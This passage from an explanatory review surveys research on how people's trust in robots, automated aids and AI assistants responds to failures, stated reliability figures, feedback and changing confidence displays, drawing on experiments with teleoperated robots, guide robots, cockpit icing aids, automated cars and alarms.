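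In another experiment on the same course, researchers changed the interface so that operators had a poorer sense of what was happening around the robot. Operators then relied on the autonomous mode more and reported higher trust, but they rated the robot's performance lower, although it was no worse. The most likely explanation is that driving had become harder, so operators had more reason to hand control to the robot, whatever they thought of it.

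Based on the timing results, the team recommends that an operator's first interactions with a robot always be stable, if necessary through a short controlled introduction. If reliability does drop early, they recommend corrective steps such as explaining the cause. The explanation seems useful because it could help operators recognise the conditions in which the robot fails. The stable introduction is riskier. It would protect trust, but if the robot will often fail in normal use, it also gives the operator a false picture of the robot's reliability. The operator could then rely on the robot too much and might be slower to take over.

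### When a guide robot gets it wrong once

Other experiments have examined robots that guide people out of a building. Unlike an operator, a person being guided can follow the robot or ignore it but can't take control of it.

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) ran two experiments, with 106 and 129 participants recruited online, who had to find the exit of a virtual maze that looked like an office. The pressure to hurry came from a cash bonus in one version and from the risk of not surviving in the other. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. The robot could lead them straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wander for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stop in a corner with no exit.

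Poor guidance reduced self-reported trust by 53%. Trust also correlated strongly with the decision to use the robot (0.745), much more so than in the slalom experiments. Part of this correlation may come from the question, which asked people whether they had trusted the robot when they made that decision. Someone who had just chosen the robot might say yes to be consistent. The choice was also simpler, because participants made it once per round and had no other tasks.

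In the pilot studies, participants didn't always recognise that a robot had failed. Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched the whole maze except the place where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another robot got stuck against a wall near the exit, and participants didn't understand that it had failed. The researchers dropped these versions and kept failures that people would notice, so the 53% figure describes obvious failures. A less obvious failure might reduce trust in the robot only slightly, even if it wasted much more of the person's time.

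The same research group got a very different result in a physical experiment in 2016. A guide robot led 26 people through an office building, then the researchers set off a smoke alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot, although half of them had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. The alarm and the shortage of time may have mattered more than what they had just seen, or they may have assumed that a robot built for emergencies would work in one. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) acknowledge that some of the group's experiments conflict with their own account of trust, which is based on how people weigh risks. Lewis and colleagues describe similar results from other work with robots, in which errors lowered people's ratings of a robot's reliability and trustworthiness but did not affect whether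 they followed its advice.

*Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2012) also found that people kept following a robot that had misled them. Twelve people walked beside a small robot and drove it by hand through a maze of one-way arrows taped to the floor. A screen on the robot recommended directions, which an experimenter secretly chose. The directions were good on the first and last of four runs, but on the middle two the robot recommended either an unnecessarily long route or a dead end.

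Participants disregarded 38 of 514 directions, or 7%. This understates how often they doubted the robot, because whenever they left its route, it planned a new one from where they were, which they could then follow. Among those who met the dead end immediately after the good first run, all but one followed the directions, although they could have solved the maze by looking ahead. Trust ratings fell during the bad runs and recovered on the last run, but nobody gave the robot the top rating of 10 again, as several had on the first run. With 12 participants, the changes in trust and in following directions were not statistically significant.

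### Can later successes repair the damage?

Research on simulated automation also suggests that trust can recover, at a speed that depends on the failures. In an experiment by Lee and Moray that Lewis and colleagues describe, an automated system developed a fault that continued from trial to trial. Trust reached its lowest point only after six trials and then slowly rose, even though the fault remained. Inertia could explain the delay, and trust may have recovered because operators had learned what the fault did and how to work around it. This fits other studies Lewis and colleagues cite, in which people who knew about faults beforehand did not necessarily lose trust. Trust took longer to recover from large faults than from small ones, and faults that varied in size damaged it more than large constant ones.

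A machine that is unreliable from the start may have more trouble earning trust. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, asked people to judge whether a pattern of squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was 51 to 49 and the pattern was visible for only 1.2 seconds, so the task was hard unaided. An automated aid recommended an answer on each of 300 trials. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other. The 98 participants rated their trust in the aid after every ten trials.

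Trust fell in the first group, and even in the group whose aid was improving. In a second experiment, where accuracy started at 70% instead of 50%, trust rose as the aid improved. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough.

The experiment is an unusually hard test for the improving aid. On a choice between two colours, an aid that is right half the time is no better than guessing. Participants never found out which answers were correct, so they could notice the improvement only by comparing the aid's answers with their own uncertain impressions. An operator who sees a robot get through one corridor after another has much better evidence that it has improved. The results may therefore reflect how hard improvement is to detect more than an unwillingness to forgive a bad start.

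Rittenberg and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that failures reduce trust faster than successes rebuild it, and that the order of failures affects how trust changes. People also seem to tolerate a certain number of errors. In one of the reviewed experiments, from 2017, participants began with 30 trials in which the aid was always right. Trust then declined steadily during a block of trials in which the aid was 70% reliable, but not during blocks at 80% or 90%.

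*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, 2026) used bets to measure how reliable people thought a robot was. Successes restored perceived reliability after a failure, and a success immediately after a failure had the same effect as a success with no failure before it.

This is compatible with failures counting for more than successes, since five successes would make up for one failure if each failure took away ten points and each success always added two. It is harder to reconcile with the slalom finding that early failures hold back recovery, which implies that later successes count for less. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. A bet concerns what the robot is likely to do, while an answer about trust may also reflect irritation or unease. The kind of failure may also explain the difference. Operators on the slalom course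 went through a long unreliable stretch with their pay at stake, and people may react to that differently than to a single mistake.

### What happens over more than a few runs

The slalom results on timing come from few people. Yanco reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that 12 operators drove without confidence indicators and another 16 drove with them on the screen. Each operator experienced every pattern, which makes the comparison more efficient, but a handful of unusual people could still shift the averages. The team's chapter in Mittu and colleagues reports that older operators tended to stay in their preferred mode and switched less, so a sample with more of them would probably have reacted differently to the same failures.

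The team also brought operators back for repeated sessions and found no significant differences between the second and sixth sessions on any measure. They conclude that an operator's early behaviour predicts their behaviour over the short term. In the same experiment, people familiar with robots trusted the robot less, switched modes less often and divided control better than people who were not, though overall performance was no different. Their lower trust went with more appropriate reliance, perhaps because they supervised the robot more closely.

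Six sessions are still very different from months of daily work. An operator on the slalom course could expect trouble in three of the five runs, but a robot in regular use might go weeks without a serious mistake. After seeing hundreds of successes, an operator may dismiss the first failure as a fluke or no longer be watching closely enough to notice it. Repeated failures may also affect operators differently from isolated ones. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) point out that researchers have mostly studied single failures, and they examine how the type and sequence of failures affect people's views of a robot they work with.

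The slalom experiments also did not test what happens when a robot fails the first time someone uses it. Every operator began with a reliable run, so the advice to protect first impressions is based on later failures. A direct test would give some operators the unreliable stretch on their first run and others on their fifth, then compare when each group took over in the runs that followed.

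## Is it better to tell operators how reliable a machine is or to let them find out?

Operators on the slalom course had to work out the robot's reliability from its mistakes. The researchers could instead have told them how often it would take a wrong turn. Psychologists call the first way of learning a probability "experience" and the second "description". Both could in principle lead to the same belief, but people who have read a probability often choose differently from people who have learned it by watching events, a difference known as the description-experience gap.

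Operators who find out for themselves can misjudge a robot's reliability, partly because rare failures often don't show up in a short series of runs. Suppose that a robot succeeds on 95% of its runs and 100 operators each watch 20 runs. About 36 operators will see no failures (0.95²⁰ is 36%), 38 will see one and 26 will see two or more. If they go by what they saw, the first group will put the robot's reliability at 100%, the second at 95% and the third at 90% or lower. Only the second group will be right, even though nobody was careless. An operator would have to watch 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 299 runs if the robot were 99% reliable.

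*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. In a typical problem, people choose between a certain $3 and an 80% chance of $4. Most people who read this description take the certain $3, but most who learn the odds by drawing sample payments from each option prefer the gamble. Small samples were the largest cause of this difference, because people stopped drawing before they had seen every possible result. But some difference remained even when the samples matched the true odds.

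Experience can also override a description that people have in front of them. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, most start by accepting the certain loss. After fewer than five rounds with feedback, they prefer the gamble, although the average loss is the same. An operator faces a similar choice between making the small, certain effort of close supervision and risking an occasional serious failure. Someone who knows a robot fails once in 20 runs might still stop watching after a few uneventful ones.

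### How estimates change after each outcome

In experiments published in 2022, Hutchinson, Strickland, Farrell and Loft had students classify ships on a simulated maritime display with help from an automated aid. After each recommendation from the aid, the students accepted or rejected it, learned the correct answer, and estimated the probability that the next recommendation would be right. In most conditions the aid's reliability changed without warning, in one case from 90% to 30% and back.

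The estimates moved towards the true reliability but didn't fully catch up with it. The latest outcome strongly affected them, even though a correct recommendation did not make the next one any more likely to be correct.

Later modelling of 240 students' estimates compared several accounts of how they learned. One was the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The simple model of trust on the slalom course, which moved a fifth of the way towards 1 or 0 each time, is a delta rule with α = 0.2. The model that fitted best in seven of the eight experimental conditions runs two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. A person uses the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than some threshold, which suggests that something has changed, and then switches to the fast one.

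Suppose that both estimates start at 0.90, that α is 0.02 for the slow one and 0.30 for the fast one, and that the threshold is 0.30:

| Outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Estimate the person uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Failure | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Success | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.87 |

This person keeps trusting the aid after its first failure, stops after the second, and trusts it again after a single success. The example uses invented numbers, but it shows how one person can seem both stubborn and quick to overreact.

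Students also differed a great deal. For 83% of them, one of the models clearly fitted better than the rest. Within that group, depending on the condition, one of the two delta-rule models fitted best for 26% to 61% of students, and a model in which the estimate never changed fitted best for 7% to 47%. At most 9% seemed to give every past outcome equal weight, which would be the right approach if reliability were constant. All the students had received the correct answer after every recommendation and had no other task. Operators who have to steer a robot and aren't told the correct answer would probably learn more slowly.

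### When the stated figure is wrong

A stated figure avoids these sampling problems only if it is accurate, and it may not be if engineers tested the machine in easier conditions than the operator's. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) had participants do two tasks at once with the help of automation that was 75% reliable. They told one group that it was 90% reliable, another 75% and a third 60%. They followed participants for two days in one experiment and four in another.

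At first, each group expected the reliability it had been told. After the first day, the estimates of the group told 90% no longer differed from the actual reliability. The group told 60% kept underestimating it until the end of both experiments. Yet there were few differences in how the groups used the automation, and use generally stayed the same or increased with experience.

A delta rule can't explain why only the low figure had a lasting effect, because it would correct a 15-point error at the same speed in either direction. Perhaps people with low expectations discount a machine's successes. Another possibility is that estimates tend to settle a little too low whatever people are told. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate imperfect automation, possibly because they expect machines to be flawless. A group that starts at 90% may then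 end up close to 75%, while a group that starts at 60% stays below that. In that case, the high figure would have seemed harmless only because it offset a general tendency to underestimate.

That would be a poor reason to exaggerate a robot's reliability, because an operator who overrates the robot on the first day could have an accident before experience corrects the mistake. Equal use also doesn't show that both groups relied on the automation at the right moments.

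In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) did find an effect on use. In three studies, they gave people subtly different descriptions of how well an automated alerting system was likely to perform. In the last study, younger and older adults used the system while receiving packages and dispatching trucks in a simulated warehouse. The descriptions changed how much people depended on the system, even after they had seen some successes and failures. With more experience, the differences apparently disappeared, and participants relied on the system according to the errors they had seen when the alarm sounded. The two sets of results are compatible if descriptions affect use mainly at the beginning, when people have little other information about the system.

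### Feedback and stated figures compared

Experiments on phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal information, have compared description and experience directly. In an earlier abstract of *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues pointed out that most research on automation had varied reliability only through experience, although a designer could also state it. They planned to measure how much people said they trusted the warnings and whether people complied with them.

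Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, ran two experiments in which an automated system helped people detect phishing emails. They varied the system's reliability, whether they told participants the figure, and whether they gave them feedback. Feedback brought both self-reported trust and trust measured from behaviour closer to the system's reliability. Telling participants the figure increased only self-reported trust. Phishing emails were not rare in these experiments, so the gap between the effects of description and experience can't have come only from people failing to encounter rare events.

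A similar contrast appears with conversational AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on a language model. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured whether it persuaded people in the fifth.

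When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, a consistently helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two assistants were equally persuasive. Participants without feedback couldn't tell that the unhelpful assistant was wrong, even though they had four chances to notice and had answered two of the first four questions correctly and with high confidence. When feedback helped, it mostly lowered reliance on bad assistants, because reliance was high from the start.

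Feedback does not always bring operators' trust into line with a machine's reliability. In the experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues described earlier, trust fell even as an aid improved, perhaps because participants never learned which answers were right. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) reports an experiment that gave people immediate feedback on their performance. Trust still fell, both in the group whose aid became more reliable and in the group whose aid became less reliable. This makes it less likely that missing feedback fully explains the earlier result. But the feedback was about how well people did with the aid's help, so they may have learned less about the aid than if they had seen each of its recommendations marked right or wrong.

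Operators can often see when a robot fails, such as when it hits a wall, but other failures stay hidden. If a robot inspects a tank and reports no cracks, the operator may not find out for months whether it missed one. Operators most need a stated reliability figure in such cases, because they can learn almost nothing about the robot's error rate by watching it.

### Which figure to state

"90% reliable" can describe several different things, and which one operators are told affects what they do. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested three versions with 60 participants in a simulated drone task. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automated detector searched photographs for a person who posed a threat. They could check the photographs themselves, but lost sight of the circle while doing so. Each participant did 50 trials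 with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one.

The less reliable detector gave these results:

| | Threat present | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 13 | 11 |
| Silence | 2 | 24 |

The detector was correct on 37 of 50 trials (74%), and one group learned only this overall accuracy. A second group learned the predictive values, which are the chances that an alert or a silence is correct. These were 54% for alerts (13 of 24) and 92% for silences (24 of 26). The third group learned the detection rates, which are the chances that the detector is correct when a photograph does or does not contain a threat. It caught 87% of the threats (13 of 15) and stayed silent on 69% of the safe trials (24 of 35).

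Participants need to know how likely a threat is once the detector has gone off or stayed silent, and only the predictive values give that probability directly. Someone who knows the detection rates must combine them with how common threats are. People find this hard, and Du and colleagues did not tell participants how common threats were. A participant who mistook 69% for the chance that there was no threat when the detector stayed silent would check the photographs far too often, because the real chance was 92%.

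The table below shows how often participants left the photographs unchecked and reported nothing when the detector was silent:

| Figure stated | Less reliable detector (74% accurate) | More reliable detector (90% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% |
| Detection rates | 38% | 60% |

Despite these large differences in reliance, Du and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the three groups. The predictive values had no such effect on how people responded to alerts. All three groups checked alerts more than they needed to, and some participants said they found the tracking task boring and preferred looking at the photographs. The groups given overall accuracy or predictive values had similar total scores, and both scored higher than the group given detection rates.

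Under the take-over rule, operators should have checked either every silence or none, because each carried the same 8% risk of a missed threat. Never checking was probably best, since a check would rarely find a threat and always interrupted the tracking. Du and colleagues instead treat leaving 92% of silences unchecked as close to ideal, because 92% of silences were correct. The group given predictive values still came closest to never checking.

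Earlier research on a combat identification aid also supports telling operators predictive values. As Du and colleagues describe it, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) asked people to distinguish friendly from hostile soldiers. The aid was always right when it identified a soldier as friendly, but an "unknown" response could mean a friendly, hostile or neutral soldier. Half of the participants were told how likely this ambiguous response was to mean a real target, which had a positive effect on their trust and reliance. By contrast, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people roughly what share of faults an automated monitor would catch overall, "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". They saw no clear benefit compared with an earlier study in which people had not been told.

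Telling people a machine's error rate may also reassure them, whatever the rate is. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who were told the false-alarm rate of a target recognition system trusted it more than people who were not, and trust was no lower when the rate was high. The system's overall reliability was the same whether the false-alarm rate was high or low, so equal trust may have been reasonable. But a manufacturer could not conclude from higher trust that operators had understood the figure.

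Operators would also need to know how many trials a reliability figure is based on. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes an experiment on spotting impostors in which some participants learned that an AI had picked out the real person in one of five sets, "equal to a 20% accuracy rate". That figure is exact for those five sets, but one success in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72% on new ones. A robot supplier's report of 80% success after five test runs would be just as imprecise.

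### Explaining when and why a machine fails

If a machine's failures follow a recognisable pattern, operators can learn from experience which stretches of a route to drive by hand. They can't learn this from a single average reliability figure, but designers can also describe the pattern to them directly.

In a 2002 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, which Du and colleagues recount, participants viewed 200 photographs of terrain in which a camouflaged soldier might be hiding. Half of the participants then learned how many errors a decision aid had made in total, and they rated the aid more favourably than those who were not told. People may remember a machine's errors more readily than its successes, in which case learning the total would correct an overly harsh impression.

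In further experiments published in 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who had watched the aid make errors came to distrust it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err raised both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted. An explanation can therefore make failures seem excusable without helping anyone predict them. Telling operators that a robot has difficulty with reflective floors helps those who can see the floor judge when to take over, but telling them that its vision software sometimes makes mistakes does not.

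Operators' expectations about when automation will be reliable can affect whether they notice a failure. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Vanessa Bowden and colleagues tested this with a simulated air traffic control task. Automation found and resolved conflicts between aircraft, but missed one. The researchers used instructions to vary how reliable participants expected the automation to be when the miss occurred. Participants were better at detecting the miss when they expected low reliability at that point. They trusted the automation more when they expected high reliability, and trust grew with time on the task until the failure.

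The description alone produced this change in behaviour, since nobody had yet seen the automation fail. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found only small differences in use, but their participants saw an aid fail a quarter of the time and could soon judge it for themselves. Before a first failure, operators have only the description to suggest that they should keep watching. A warning limited to certain periods is also easier to act on than a permanent instruction to be careful. Signals that change from moment to moment take this idea further.

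### When a figure changes decisions, and for how long

Giving people a figure for a machine's reliability generally affects what they say about the machine more than what they do with it. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, measured both in people who received predictions from a machine-learning model. With other factors in the experiment set aside, the model's stated accuracy accounted for 3.5% of the variation in self-reported trust. It had real but small effects on behaviour, accounting for 0.7% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model and 0.8% in how often they switched to its answer.

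Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found in large randomised experiments that the effect of a model's stated accuracy also depends on how people see the model perform. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar analogies to explain a system's accuracy. The analogies could improve understanding, but this did not necessarily lead to better reliance or team performance.

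*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows that people can know how accurate an AI is and still make too little use of its answers. Participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own. After seeing the answers of an AI that they knew had been right about 76% of the time, they reached only 49.8%. If the AI was equally accurate on these questions, copying all its answers would have brought them to about 76%, and copying a randomly chosen third would have roughly matched the score they got. Participants then saw explanations of the AI's answers, which did not raise accuracy further. In another recent test, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback designed to correct people's trust did not make their use of automated advice more accurate.

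How long a stated reliability figure influences an operator probably depends on how many outcomes they see afterwards. Under a delta rule with learning rate α, the starting estimate has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ after n outcomes. This weight halves after about three outcomes if α = 0.2, and after about 34 if α = 0.02. An operator who runs a robot 50 times a day could therefore replace the manufacturer's figure with their own impression within hours or days, while one who runs it twice a month might still be relying on the figure a year later.

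If failures are rare, the operator's own impression can be less accurate than the stated figure. Someone who starts from a correct figure of 95% and then sees 50 successes in a row will, with α = 0.02, believe that the robot is 98% reliable. A one-off briefing does not correct this drift. Du and colleagues kept the figures on the screen throughout their experiment, and the figures continued to influence participants even though they received feedback after every trial. Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave theirs only as an introduction. The tasks differed in too many other ways to attribute the lasting influence to the permanent display, but an experiment could settle the question by giving two groups the same figure, leaving it on the screen for only one of them, and introducing a failure several weeks later.

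## Does a confidence signal that changes from moment to moment beat one overall figure?

An operator who knows only a machine's average reliability can't tell when to doubt it, as on the factory route described earlier. A confidence signal that drops in hard cases can help, but only if the operator notices the drop and can act on it.

### Icing advice in the cockpit

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of information comes from research on aircraft icing. Ice changes how an aircraft flies, but Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) note that these changes are hard to sense and that sensors at the time mainly detected the ice itself, not its effect. A pilot recovering from an icing stall also needs to know where the ice is, because an iced wing and an iced tail require roughly opposite control movements.

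When Sarter et al. tested decision aids for icing, accurate information improved how pilots handled it, but inaccurate information made it worse than having no aid. The harm was greatest when the icing was unfamiliar and when the display gave commands instead of describing the state of the aircraft.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, examined whether pilots would use a decision aid better if they could see its confidence change. Thirty instructor pilots, split into two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. One group knew only that the aid was 70% reliable overall. The other had a trend display of the aid's confidence on the current approach and the previous four.

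Pilots with the trend display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, reports that the group who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task. These pilots were more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, especially when they were busy. Those with the trend display were better at rejecting wrong advice after checking an information panel.

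The reversals are the most interesting result because they show the pilots using the signal after they had acted. A pilot who knows that the aid had little confidence in its advice can treat the first response as a guess and watch for signs that it has failed, while one who knows only that the aid is usually right has more reason to persist.

The experiment does not show which part of the display helped. Pilots may have learned from the history how much the aid's confidence varied, or they may have looked only at the current value. The confidence was also accurate by design, so the results show only what pilots can do with a good signal. Many of the robot failure predictors described earlier are too poor at distinguishing failures from successes to offer the same help.

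It is also unclear how much attention the display took. Pilots had to watch for an equipment failure that occurred once per session, and nobody in either group noticed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the trend display was no extra burden. But Price points out that a task everyone fails can't reveal a difference between the groups.

### Cars that show their uncertainty

Unlike a pilot flying an approach, who is already paying attention to the aircraft, the driver of an automated car may be looking at something else when the car's confidence falls. The display therefore has to draw the driver's attention back to the road as well as show how far to trust the car.

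Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, had people do other tasks in a simulated automated car. Some drivers saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had a longer time to collision (the seconds left before a crash if nothing changes speed or direction) than drivers who weren't shown the symbol. They also seemed more aware of the traffic situation and knew more about the automation's limits, yet they rated their trust in the car higher.

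*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes another 2013 experiment, in which Helldin and colleagues used seven bars on the instrument panel to show the car's level of uncertainty. Drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks, but took over faster when they had to.

Kunze and colleagues then ran a more detailed test with 34 drivers. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the drivers searched for targets on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility from about a kilometre to 90 metres at its thickest. For one group, the instrument panel showed an animated heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. The screen also flashed red for half a second at each increase.

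At the end of the drive, in thick fog, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane while another car was passing on the right. The automated car issued a take-over request 7 seconds, or about 220 metres at that speed, before it would have hit the stopped vehicle.

| | With heartbeat display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision during the take-over | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Time until the driver first steered, braked or accelerated | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
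| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

The difference in reaction time was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. Drivers with the heartbeat display drove more safely once they had control, probably because they had already looked at the traffic. When the fog thickened, 40 seconds before the take-over request, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points, while the other group's hardly changed.

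Trust ratings also fell in thick fog only among drivers with the display, although both groups could see the fog. Drivers without the display may not have realised that fog affected the car's sensors. If so, part of the benefit came from learning why the car might fail, and explaining this in the briefing might have achieved some of that benefit without a display. Kunze and colleagues didn't test this. Neither their comparison group nor Beller and colleagues' was given an overall reliability figure. These experiments therefore show that a changing signal can beat no signal, which is easier than beating an accurate overall figure.

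However, drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat display in the period before the take-over and completed fewer searches on the tablet, even in clear weather. They reported more effort and disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep monitoring the display over long periods in a car that seldom fails, and cite research in which people who watched such displays for a long time missed changes in them.

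Drivers in Helldin and colleagues' study apparently found it easier to do other things when they had an uncertainty display. The heartbeat display took extra effort, and this difference may be partly because the tablet search needed the same visual attention as the heartbeat. Each driver in the heartbeat experiment took over only once, and everyone met the fog in the same order, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the safety benefit or the extra effort would last over months of driving.

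In some newer studies, people watch recorded drives with the car's uncertainty drawn over the road and rate how safe they feel. This can help designers choose a clear display, but because viewers can't take control of the car, it doesn't show whether the display helps drivers take over in time.

### Alarms with more than two levels

An alarm can also report confidence. Most alarms are binary (on or off), but a likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable or urgent the danger is. Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* (2016) explains why the extra levels might help. Engineers often set an alarm's threshold very low so that it catches every critical event, which produces many false alarms. Operators then lose trust in the alarm and may respond slowly or not at all (the "cry wolf" effect).

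Imagine a robot that passes 1,000 objects, 20 of which would block its path. Its alarm goes off for 19 of these, but also for 76 harmless objects, so only one alarm in five is real. A likelihood alarm might divide the same 95 warnings as follows:

| Level | Real obstacles | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| Amber | 4 | 66 | 6% |

The operator can respond to a red warning at once and check amber ones when there is time. The alarm makes as many mistakes as before, but most of them now interrupt the operator less. However, the operator may learn to ignore amber warnings, four of which are real.

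Early results were encouraging. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe describe a 1988 experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz in which people did a tracking task alongside a task monitored by an alarm. When the tracking was difficult, a likelihood alarm improved performance on the monitored task but did not affect the tracking. In 2002, St. John and Manes found that likelihood information made people more accurate at a visual search, but their participants had no second task.

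In their own two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from using a three-level alert instead of a binary one. The pilots used a joystick to hold a cursor on a target, as a stand-in for flying, and watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within 3 miles. The binary alert either warned of a conflict or stayed silent. The three-level alert added a middle warning for the hardest cases, which were aircraft that would pass at 3 or 4 miles.

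In the first experiment, the pilots' tracking was worse with three levels, mainly when the alert was a coloured border rather than a spoken warning. When tracking was difficult, the third level slowed their responses in the first experiment and made them less accurate in the second. Sorkin and colleagues had found the opposite.

The alerts themselves suggest an explanation. From the counts that Wickens and Colcombe give, one can work out how often each signal accompanied a real conflict:

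| Signal | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Binary: conflict | 78% (36 of 46) | 72% (42 of 58) |
| Binary: silence | 29% (10 of 34) | 18% (4 of 22) |
| Three-level: conflict | 81% (30 of 37) | 71% (30 of 42) |
| Three-level: possible conflict | 48% (10 of 21) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| Three-level: silence | 28% (7 of 25) | 14% (3 of 21) |

The third alert level gave the pilots another signal to interpret but no more information. In the first experiment, the most serious warning was hardly more likely to be right than an ordinary binary alert, and in the second it was slightly less likely. Resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well reports separate different outcomes, was slightly lower with three levels than with two (0.053 against 0.058 in the first experiment and 0.055 against 0.059 in the second).

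False alarms also did little harm, so a third alert level had little to correct. Pilots in the second experiment detected conflicts much more accurately and tracked better than those in the first, even though the second had four false alarms for every miss and the first had equal numbers. At least 70% of the binary alerts in the second experiment were still correct. Wickens and Colcombe warn that this figure can fall well below 50% in systems that look for rare events, as in the robot example, and the cry wolf effect could be much worse. A likelihood alarm could help more in such systems, provided that its top level is more accurate.

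### Following the confidence is not the same as deciding well

Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 students look at simulated radar images for one second each and report whether each one contained an enemy target. On some trials, before answering, the students saw an aid's confidence that a target was present, which was 75%, 50% or 25%. These figures were exact, in that each matched the share of images given that figure that did contain a target. On other trials there was no aid. The researchers told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete.

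On clear images, students reported a target on 77%, 52% and 34% of trials at the three levels. Spain and Bliss describe this as calibrated because the students' answers followed the aid's confidence. But matching a probability is a poor way to decide. On the 75% trials, someone who can't see the image will be right 75% of the time by always saying "target", but only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) by saying it on a random 75% of those trials.

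The averages that Spain and Bliss report imply that the students were right on only about 70% of clear images at both the 75% and 25% levels. On poor images, they were right about 64% of the time at the 75% level and 53% at the 25% level. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always said "target" at the 75% level and "no target" at the 25% level. They should have been able to beat that, because they could also see the images.

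Students also raised more false alarms when the aid showed higher confidence. On clear images without a target, they reported a target 63% of the time when the aid showed 75% confidence, compared with 36% when they had no aid. Spain and Bliss consider this a drawback of showing confidence. Some increase is reasonable, though, because a vague impression of a target is more likely to be right when targets are common.

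The description of the aid mattered only when the images were poor. At 75% confidence, students who believed the aid was advanced reported a target on 85% of trials, compared with 74% for those who believed it was obsolete. The aid's confidence reports were equally accurate for both groups, so its reputation changed how much students relied on it but provided no useful information about the image.

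### Why some changing signals make no difference

Price found that confidence displays, including numbers and facial expressions, did not change trust or performance compared with no confidence display when people used a decision aid to choose prescription drug plans. This result makes format alone an unlikely explanation for why studies of uncertainty displays disagree, although *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* suggests that format might explain it.

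What limits the person's performance may be a better guide to when a confidence report helps. Price distinguishes tasks in which people lack information from those in which they have more than they can process. Someone comparing many drug plans already has too many figures to hold in mind, and a confidence report adds another. A pilot who can't feel where the ice is lacks information, and the aid's confidence helps to supply it. Being busy doesn't cancel this benefit, since the icing pilots who knew only the overall figure used the aid worst when they were under pressure.

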